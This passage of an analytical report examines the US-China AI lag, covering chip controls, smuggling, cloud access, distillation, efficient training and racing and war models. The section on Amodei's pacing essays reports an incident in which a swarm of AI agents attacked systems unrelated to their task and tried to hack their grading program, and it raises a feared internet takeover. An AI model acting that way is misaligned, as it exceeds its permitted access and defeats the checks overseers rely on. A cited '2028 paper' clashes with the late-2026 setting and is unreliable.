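| DeepSeek's own view, mid-2026 | Unconfirmed minutes | 12 to 18 months |

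Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download. The fourth row is only a rough guide to Chinese AI, but CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put the top Chinese and American models 2.7% apart in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported about 3% in October. But percentages depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models, and a private test is harder to prepare for.

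Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23, 2026, and says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). The company had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, which is a reason to wait for outside tests of GLM-5.4.

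A Chinese lag of six to eight months behind the United States is a fair summary for mid-2026. This covers only released models, not those that laboratories in either country were using internally.

### Why a tenfold gap becomes a few months

Models improve with the logarithm of compute, and the compute behind the best ones grows very fast, so a follower soon reaches the leader's earlier level. If effective compute grows 17-fold a year, the lag formula used earlier turns a sevenfold compute gap into a lag of about eight months and a twentyfold gap into one of almost thirteen. The eight-month lag is close to CAISI's estimates, and the thirteen-month lag falls within DeepSeek's own range. This match is closer than one should expect, because the 17-fold figure rests partly on Amodei's guess about efficiency.

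A single training run also uses only a small part of a country's compute. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. A Chinese company that gets enough Ascend chips can therefore still build such a model, but more slowly than it could with GB300s.

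However, the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. The rest goes to testing designs and data, training smaller versions and improving the finished model. A laboratory with few chips can copy a design that works, but it can try fewer ideas of its own. After release, the shortage also limits how many copies of the model a country can run.

### Smuggling

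Smuggled chips usually reach China through a buyer in a third country who resells them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures for the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons too, so the gap is only suggestive evidence.

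In December 2026, senators tried to find out from Huang how many Nvidia chips had gone to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, but he did not say (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). He told them he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China. He also said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

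McGuire's account of Megaspeed, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, shows how hard the rules are to apply. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but Alibaba then promised to be its main customer, which helped it borrow money and buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singapore company.

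Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire suspects one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The controls did not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States.

In the leaked minutes, Liang said larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He did not say how many or what kind.

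Large-scale smuggling is therefore close to certain, but estimates of its size differ more than fivefold. Smuggling probably has a modest effect on the model gap. Under the lag formula, losing a third of its compute would set China back by less than two months. The smuggled chips may have mattered more to the companies that got them, since Huawei's chips are a poor substitute when training models.

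### Remote access to overseas data centres

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips abroad. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Cloud rental is the route we know least about. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay that predates the November rule, says researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much compute it rents. If cloud companies keep track, they do not publish the figures or, as far as the essay's author knows, give them to the US government.

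The reaction to the rule suggests the amount is large. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that it expects a gap of a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, and the restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Asian data centres have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300, a Blackwell chip, was $7.72 an hour at the end of October and later fell by 7%. The drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though many other things affect chip prices.

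The sources for the Moonshot and Z.ai forecasts are anonymous, and companies that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate the harm it does. But a company that depends on investors and customers gains little from telling them its next model will be late. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a similar situation that month.

### Distillation

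Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, expects that the gap between American and Chinese models would be bigger if Chinese developers could not train on stronger models' answers (Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

It is hard to tell how much bigger from the models themselves. Users noticed that a DeepSeek model sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but it could have learned to do that from the many ChatGPT conversations people have posted online.

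The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters could explain why Kimi K3 does well on standard tests but is well behind in cyber. The filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a company that distilled Claude would collect few answers on that subject. But GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI's results put it four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. Either Z.ai built its cyber skills some other way or the explanation does not hold even for Moonshot. K3's cyber score also rests on fewer tests than the others.

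Better evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation. An anonymous source told The Business Times that this was part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release. This is one person's account of one model, but it suggests that Z.ai had been relying on distillation for its best work, and that American companies can slow a Chinese competitor without export controls.

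### More efficient training

The clearest public example of engineering around a shortage is LongCat 2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many parts and uses about 48 billion parameters at a time on average.

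A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Meituan used about 35 trillion tokens, so

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters every time would have taken 33 times as much computation. A model that did so would probably be better, so the saving for equal quality is probably less than 33-fold.

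Meituan's engineers also stored common patterns in a large memory block so that the chips had less to calculate, and split the work across the cluster in six ways. Cunningham judged the account technically feasible and consistent, and estimated that the final run took about 33 days. But Meituan has not published the duration or the failure rate, and outsiders cannot check that the run went as smoothly as it says. LongCat shows that China can complete a very large training run on its own chips, but it performs well below the leading models, so it does not show that China can build a frontier model that way.

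Kimi K3 is a stronger model than LongCat, with a similar design. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Cunningham estimates that training it took a little over twice as much compute as training LongCat, assuming Moonshot used as much text. He thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

Chinese researchers seem to have turned towards efficiency. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the October 2022 controls, China's research shifted towards compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute. Efficiency is the best documented of the four routes because companies publish their designs. But American laboratories can read those designs too, which limits how much the designs narrow the gap.

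### What Chinese developers say holds them back

According to Ostrovsky, Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on selling it advanced chips. The statement is useful evidence for supporters of denial because it is on the record and Liang had little to gain by making it.

According to leaked minutes from 2026, Liang told investors that compute explained all the differences in talent, models and applications between China and the United States. He also said that the main problem with Huawei's systems was that the company could not make enough of them.

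Other things Liang said at the same meeting are harder to fit with that. He said today's largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions in China, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on compute. Money would therefore have been a problem even if the chips had been on sale. Asked about the later stages of training, he said the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data, the examples that experts write or check by hand. He said American companies had started earlier, and the pace at which China could catch up "isn't set by money or cards" (chips). He thought it would take about a year.

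According to the minutes, DeepSeek also aims to cut its lag to between three and six months despite the limits on chips. That promise suggests its founder does not believe compute decides everything, though founders also make such promises when they are raising money.

Nobody has confirmed the documents. But Liang paused a second round of fundraising, partly out of frustration with online reports of his remarks, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a story in Fortune (2026). That makes it more likely that the leak was real, but does not show that every sentence in it is accurate. Together, the statements suggest that chips are the largest constraint on DeepSeek, and that money and labelled data constrain it noticeably less.

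### What the timing can and cannot show

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China had been free to buy chips since 2022. Part of the chip gap would probably exist even without the restrictions, since Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The lag formula can illustrate the possible effect of the controls. If the compute gap would have been threefold without them, instead of sevenfold, the lag would be a little under five months rather than eight, so the controls would account for three or four months of it. They would account for all eight months if China would otherwise have had as much compute as the United States, and for none if it would have bought no more than it did. The threefold figure is hypothetical, and better data on chips would not supply the true one, because it depends on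 purchases that never took place.

Since 2026, some of the shortage has also been Beijing's choice. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100.

Jin and colleagues studied what changed when new rules arrived by counting how often programmers copied software projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was largest around the chip controls. Chinese programmers were probably responding to the controls, but they also had a separate reason to work on open models, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and OpenAI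 did not offer it in China. The researchers describe only an association. Counting copies also measures interest in the software without showing how good the resulting models are.

Timing is even less useful for judging how the controls affected the model gap, because they took effect gradually. Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800 until late 2023, and chips work for years. A steady gap of about seven months could mean the controls had no effect, or that they stopped China from catching up. If AI progress sped up during the same period, a steady gap in months would mean a growing gap in ability.

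Both sides of the debate cite DeepSeek. When its R1 model came close to the American frontier in January 2025, critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even made Chinese engineers more inventive. Supporters answered that DeepSeek had trained on H800 chips, which were legal when Nvidia designed them for China, so R1 resulted from the loophole in the first rule. The supporters have the better argument about R1, which makes it a poor test of whether the tighter rules that followed worked.

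DeepSeek did not release a preview of V4 until April 2026, fifteen months after R1, and CAISI put it eight months behind. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The controls caused that delay if DeepSeek used the chips because it could not get enough of Nvidia's. But according to ChinaTalk, Liang said DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese hardware industry. If so, at least part of the delay came from a Chinese decision, though the controls had encouraged it.

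The remote access rule may provide the best evidence so far, because Moonshot made its forecast before the results were known. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the next major version would normally arrive around January 2027. That version will not settle much, because Moonshot has presumably done a lot of the training already and data centres have until mid-February to get licences. The version after it, due around July 2027, will be more informative. A fair test would compare Moonshot and Z.ai with companies such as Meituan that train on Chinese chips in China, because the rule should slow Moonshot and Z.ai more. However, the stronger defences against distillation arrived at about the same time as the rule, so if Moonshot is late, it will be difficult to tell which caused the delay.

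## Whether a larger lead leads to more caution

Soon after his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei told ChinaTalk that a lead of six to eight months could give American developers time to make their AI safer. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety, but if the two countries were evenly matched, both would keep pushing ahead. He added that the plan "may be futile". He also gave a reason to widen the lead by holding China back with chip controls rather than by building faster, which leaves less time to be careful.

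The argument fails if the leader keeps racing anyway, or if falling behind makes the rival more reckless.

### A model of racing and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
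- *c* is a team's capability, between 0 and a maximum of *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill decides most races and cutting corners helps little.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, between 0 and 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without a disaster if the team wins.
- *c* − *s* is a team's score. The highest score wins, so each unit of safety costs one unit of speed.
- *e* is enmity, between 0 and 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.
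- Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second-best.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader chooses safety *s*. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the second team. To win instead, the second team has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, since it starts Δ behind. Its payoff is then just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

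*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

To put this in months, suppose full safety would take 20 months of extra work and *e* is 0.5 (both numbers are invented).

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 2 months | 8 months |
| Δ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
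| Leader's safety, Δ/*e* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rival's payoff if it lets the leader win | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rival's payoff if it only just overtakes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |

With the large lead, the leader spends 16 months on safety, twice as long as its lead. It can do this because the rival could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, and the rival would rather lose than take that much risk.

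If *e* is 1, the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader can then spend only the length of its lead on safety, and the rival spends nothing.

In this model, halving the rival's enmity (*e*) makes the leader as safe as doubling the lead (Δ). Chip controls are meant to lengthen the lead, but they may also raise China's enmity by making it more afraid of losing. If tighter controls lengthened the lead from eight months to ten and raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to about 0.71.

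Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams into joint projects. But sharing technology shrinks the leader's lead, Δ. If the leader gave its rival everything, Δ would be zero, and at any enmity above zero the winner would take no precautions. A merger avoids this problem because it leaves nobody to overtake the leader. The model therefore supports Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory more than it supports handing over models while the two countries keep competing.

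The risk also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 42% if both teams know both capabilities, 56% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows either capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to the last case, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Today each company can tell from public tests roughly how many months ahead or behind it is.

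### When a wider gap raises the risk

With public information, the leader in this model always wins, so a desperate rival never gets to deploy an unsafe system. The result can change if luck also affects who wins. The following variation, which is not in the paper, has two teams and an enmity of 1. The leader's chance of winning is

½ + (Δ − *s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2*w*,

where *s*₁ is the leader's safety, *s*₂ is the rival's and *w* is the largest gap that luck can overcome. Each team's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety. A little more safety raises the payoff in proportion to the chance of winning, but it also lowers that chance. The two effects balance when a team's safety equals 2*w* times its chance of winning, up to a maximum of 1. A team that will probably lose therefore takes more risks, because its safety level matters only if it wins.

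The table uses *w* = 0.9, so luck can overcome a gap of up to 18 months if full safety takes 20.

| Lead | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Rival's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 0.8 | 44% | 9% |
| 18 months | 1.0 | 0.5 | 28% | 14% |
| 30 months | 1.0 | 0.2 | 11% | 9% |
| 38 months | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

A six-month lead lowers the risk slightly because the leader becomes more careful. With a longer lead, the leader can't become any more careful, while the rival gambles more and still has a fair chance of winning. The risk falls again once the rival is so far behind that even gambling rarely works.

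This rise in the middle appears only if *w* is above 0.75, which means luck can overcome a lead of more than 15 months. With less luck, a wider gap always makes the race safer. Supporters of denial believe that compute largely determines capability, which leaves little room for luck, so it is consistent for them to expect a larger lead to make the race safer. Someone who expects a new algorithm to let a small laboratory jump ahead has more reason to worry about a desperate rival.

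The original model also includes only the risk from the winner's AI. A Chinese laboratory that finished ten months later with an unsafe system could still cause a disaster, however careful the American winner had been. The winner's caution protects against this only if other laboratories adopt its safety methods or its AI can defend against the later one. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

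The leader's caution also depends on whom a disaster would hurt. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every team equally. Many accidents, however, would mainly hurt the country that caused them. If the rival were no worse off after an American failure than after an American success, it would have less reason to overtake, and the leader in the small-lead example above could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.6.

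Theorists disagree about whether a worse potential disaster makes competitors more careful. In the original model it does, because losing to a rival seems mild by comparison, which makes *e* small. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains a large advantage, competitors keep racing "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A team that expects its rival to go ahead gets little protection from waiting, because the disaster would hit both.

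These models mostly take the lead as given, but countries also react to each other's efforts to widen it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race too. If so, a country that speeds up to build a lead may end up in a faster race with about the same lead. Withholding chips carries less of this risk as long as the rival cannot get them elsewhere.

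### What Amodei's pacing essays say about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

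His plan has three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries.

Amodei's essay, as reported in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed down more, those projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if successful, could dominate democracies militarily. The model gives the same result when *e* is 1 and the rival takes no precautions.

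Amodei's AI slowdown plan includes withholding technology from China. In his essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's Foreign Ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

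Amodei (2026) kept the same position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted safety talks with China while keeping the export controls, and he praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supported the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security measures in the defence bill. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

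But the American lead is shorter than the time Amodei wants for work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote in his September essay that "even an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the risk. According to Part 2, American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

More chip controls could not easily close that gap. If effective compute grows 17-fold a year, then by the lag formula a two-year lead requires 289 times the rival's effective compute (17 squared). Anthropic's 2028 paper cites an estimate of about 11 times as much compute, even with tighter restrictions. Either progress would have to slow in both countries, or the United States would have to accept a lead of less than a year.

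The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown of even a year or two would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. The group would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

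A leader might be able to delay for longer than its lead without being overtaken. If American companies released weaker models, or released them later, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and would slow down too. This effect is probably smaller when American companies keep their best models and methods secret, because Chinese laboratories already have less to copy.

### The six-week delay

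Part 2 also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary.

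Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month lead. In 2025, Amodei had suggested spending a quarter of the lead on safety, which is close to the first figure.

Using a model, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or around 1% of the lead. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models during the six weeks, then use what they learn when pretraining begins.

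Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything by pausing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake, because Amodei had committed to it so publicly.

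The delay set Anthropic's progress back by an estimated two to three days, but it gave the company six more weeks to prepare security for the weights before they exist. Better security would also make it harder for China to erase the lead by stealing them. If the company gained that security for a few days of progress, the delay was worthwhile. But a leader's willingness to give up a few days is weak evidence that it would give up much more for the sake of caution.

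It is also unclear whether the lead caused the delay. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that American companies had become less worried about China because they had made distillation harder and their own research was speeding up. That would fit the theory, but both reasons Amodei gave in September were about growing danger, not a growing lead. By Epoch AI's count, American models were already seven months ahead on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

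In September, OpenAI also delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slower development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The two delays came within a few months of each other, though the American lead had been about as long for years. So the better explanation is that visible danger made the companies careful and the lead made it easier for them to act.

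### Competition among American companies

America's lead over China does not give any one American company the same lead over all its competitors. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Part 2), so each has an American competitor closer behind it than any Chinese one.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second-best team, whatever country that team is in. Suppose one American company is two months ahead of another and eight months ahead of China. If enmity is 0.5 between every pair of teams, the leader is in the small-lead case and chooses a safety level of 0.2. Chip controls could double the lead over China without changing the leader's safety level, because China was not the closest competitor.

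With more competitors, the gaps between them also tend to be smaller. When capabilities are random and public, as in the earlier example, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

American companies may be less hostile to each other than the two countries are. If *e* between the companies were only 0.1, a two-month lead would be enough for full safety. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees little sign of such restraint and describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself.

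Amodei accepts that commercial competition can make companies less careful. He thinks a "Race to the Top" can partly offset this, because companies copy safety practices that help a competitor attract staff and customers. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. The method probably works best for practices that take little time or money, since a competitor can adopt those without falling behind. Amodei also admits that the method works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

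The stronger reply is that the government could protect the national lead by making all American companies slow down together. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the companies can trust a law that binds them all, while the United States and China cannot trust each other in that way. In the model, a law that required a safety level of 0.8 would remove the advantage American companies gain over each other by cutting corners. With the eight-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, China would still have no reason to overtake the United States. Companies would also need the government's help with some voluntary agreements, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, according to Amodei.

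A lead over China could make such a law easier to pass. Opponents of AI regulation argue that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct". The argument weakens as China falls further behind. But a lead does not guarantee that Congress will pass a law. Lotz reports that the states have so far led AI regulation, while the federal government has debated whether to override their laws.

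Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The United States could accept that delay and stay ahead if its lead were 6 to 12 months, but a single company only a few months ahead of its competitors might lose its lead by waiting alone. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period by itself, as an experiment.

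## Whether the prospect of a lasting lead provokes attack or retaliation

A country that expects to fall behind for good might try to stop the leader instead of racing it. It could attack the leader's data centres or withhold something the leader needs. China has so far answered American controls with trade restrictions, but some scholars think a serious American bid for dominance through AI could start a war.

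### How a shift in power can cause a war

War is wasteful, so two countries in a dispute should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but cannot reach it because one of them cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later.

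Suppose a leader and a laggard divide a prize worth 1 in each of eleven periods. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. The laggard has a 0.5 chance of winning a war in the first period. After that, the leader's new technology is ready, and the laggard's chance falls to 0.2.

A war now is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.1 = 5.4 to the laggard. A war in the second period would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = 1.9, so the leader would not need to offer more than that from then on. Even if the leader also gives up the whole of the first prize, which adds 1, peace is worth at most 2.9 to the laggard, so the laggard attacks.

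War leaves both sides worse off than an even split in every period, which would give each of them 5.5. The leader would gladly promise that split to avoid a war. But once its technology is ready, the leader could take about four-fifths of every later prize, and the laggard would be too weak to fight over it. The laggard expects this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

If the leader shared the technology and the laggard's chance stayed at 0.5, the even split would last, because neither side could ever gain by fighting. The laggard would get 5.5, slightly more than from war. Fearon points out that a rising state can therefore gain by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains.

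The laggard in this example fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It is not greedy or misinformed, and it does not expect an invasion. Fearon's historical case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia was growing more powerful. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was strong enough to get its way there. Still, Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

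### What the example leaves out

A cost of 0.1 is far too low for a war between nuclear powers. Raising it has a limited effect because a higher cost also weakens the laggard's threat to fight later, which lets the leader offer less. The laggard stops attacking only when the cost exceeds 4.5, about 40% of everything at stake over the eleven periods, though a nuclear war would almost certainly cost more than that.

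The laggard also has to care a lot about the future. Fearon's own model has no last period and gives each period a weight of *δ* relative to the one before. If *p*₁ is the leader's chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance later and *c* the laggard's cost of war, the laggard attacks when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

With the odds and the cost used here, *δ* must exceed about 0.64. A government that thinks mainly about the near future would accept its decline.

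*War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to shifts in power that are rapid as well as large. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning a war fell by 0.03 each period and reached the same 0.2 only in the eleventh period. The leader could then buy peace at every step, starting by conceding 0.8 of the first period's prize. Faster AI progress leaves less time for such concessions.

The laggard in the example knows exactly what is coming, but so does the leader, who should foresee the attack. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro showed that a military build-up the rival can fully observe never causes a war, because the threat of attack deters the build-up. War requires some uncertainty about the build-up. There is plenty of uncertainty about AI, since satellites can photograph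 a data centre but cannot detect a better algorithm.

The leader may also doubt that an attack will come. If it keeps its lead and the laggard stays peaceful, it gets at least 8.1 (11 − 2.9), compared with 5.5 from sharing and 5.4 from war. With these payoffs, it should share only if it thinks an attack is more than 96% likely. If each side lost 4 in a war, the threshold would drop to 53%. Fear of attack is therefore a weak reason to share unless the threat is very credible or the war would be very destructive.

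Finally, the example assumes that the lead lasts. If the laggard regained even odds in the fourth period, the leader would be the one about to decline, and by the same arithmetic would have a reason to attack while ahead.

### Whether anyone would go to war over AI

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They think a country might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The risk would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

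They also worry about miscalculation. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise, and a country may not know that hackers have already compromised its systems. Two countries could then go to war, each expecting to win. This is the other main cause of war in Fearon's article, where each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, argues that both causes apply to a race for superintelligence, especially the commitment problem.

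Rendall and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt that the prospect of a lasting lead would provoke an attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and politicians tend to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is currently racing towards superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

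*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence, because the players risked nothing and had to accept the prospect of superintelligence, which real politicians doubt.

Fearon is much less worried about AI than his 1995 model might suggest. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence, so getting it first would not justify a frantic race or a pre-emptive attack. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. This would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. Even perfect missile defence would not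 stop a country from smuggling bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

If he is right, an American lead would not cut China's chances as sharply as the example assumes. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken. Fearon's two works are also in some tension. In 1995 he argued that declining states fight to protect their bargaining power, and nuclear weapons protect a country's territory better than its influence over trade or its neighbours. But a government would need a very strong reason to risk its cities for influence, so his argument still makes a deliberate Chinese attack look unlikely.

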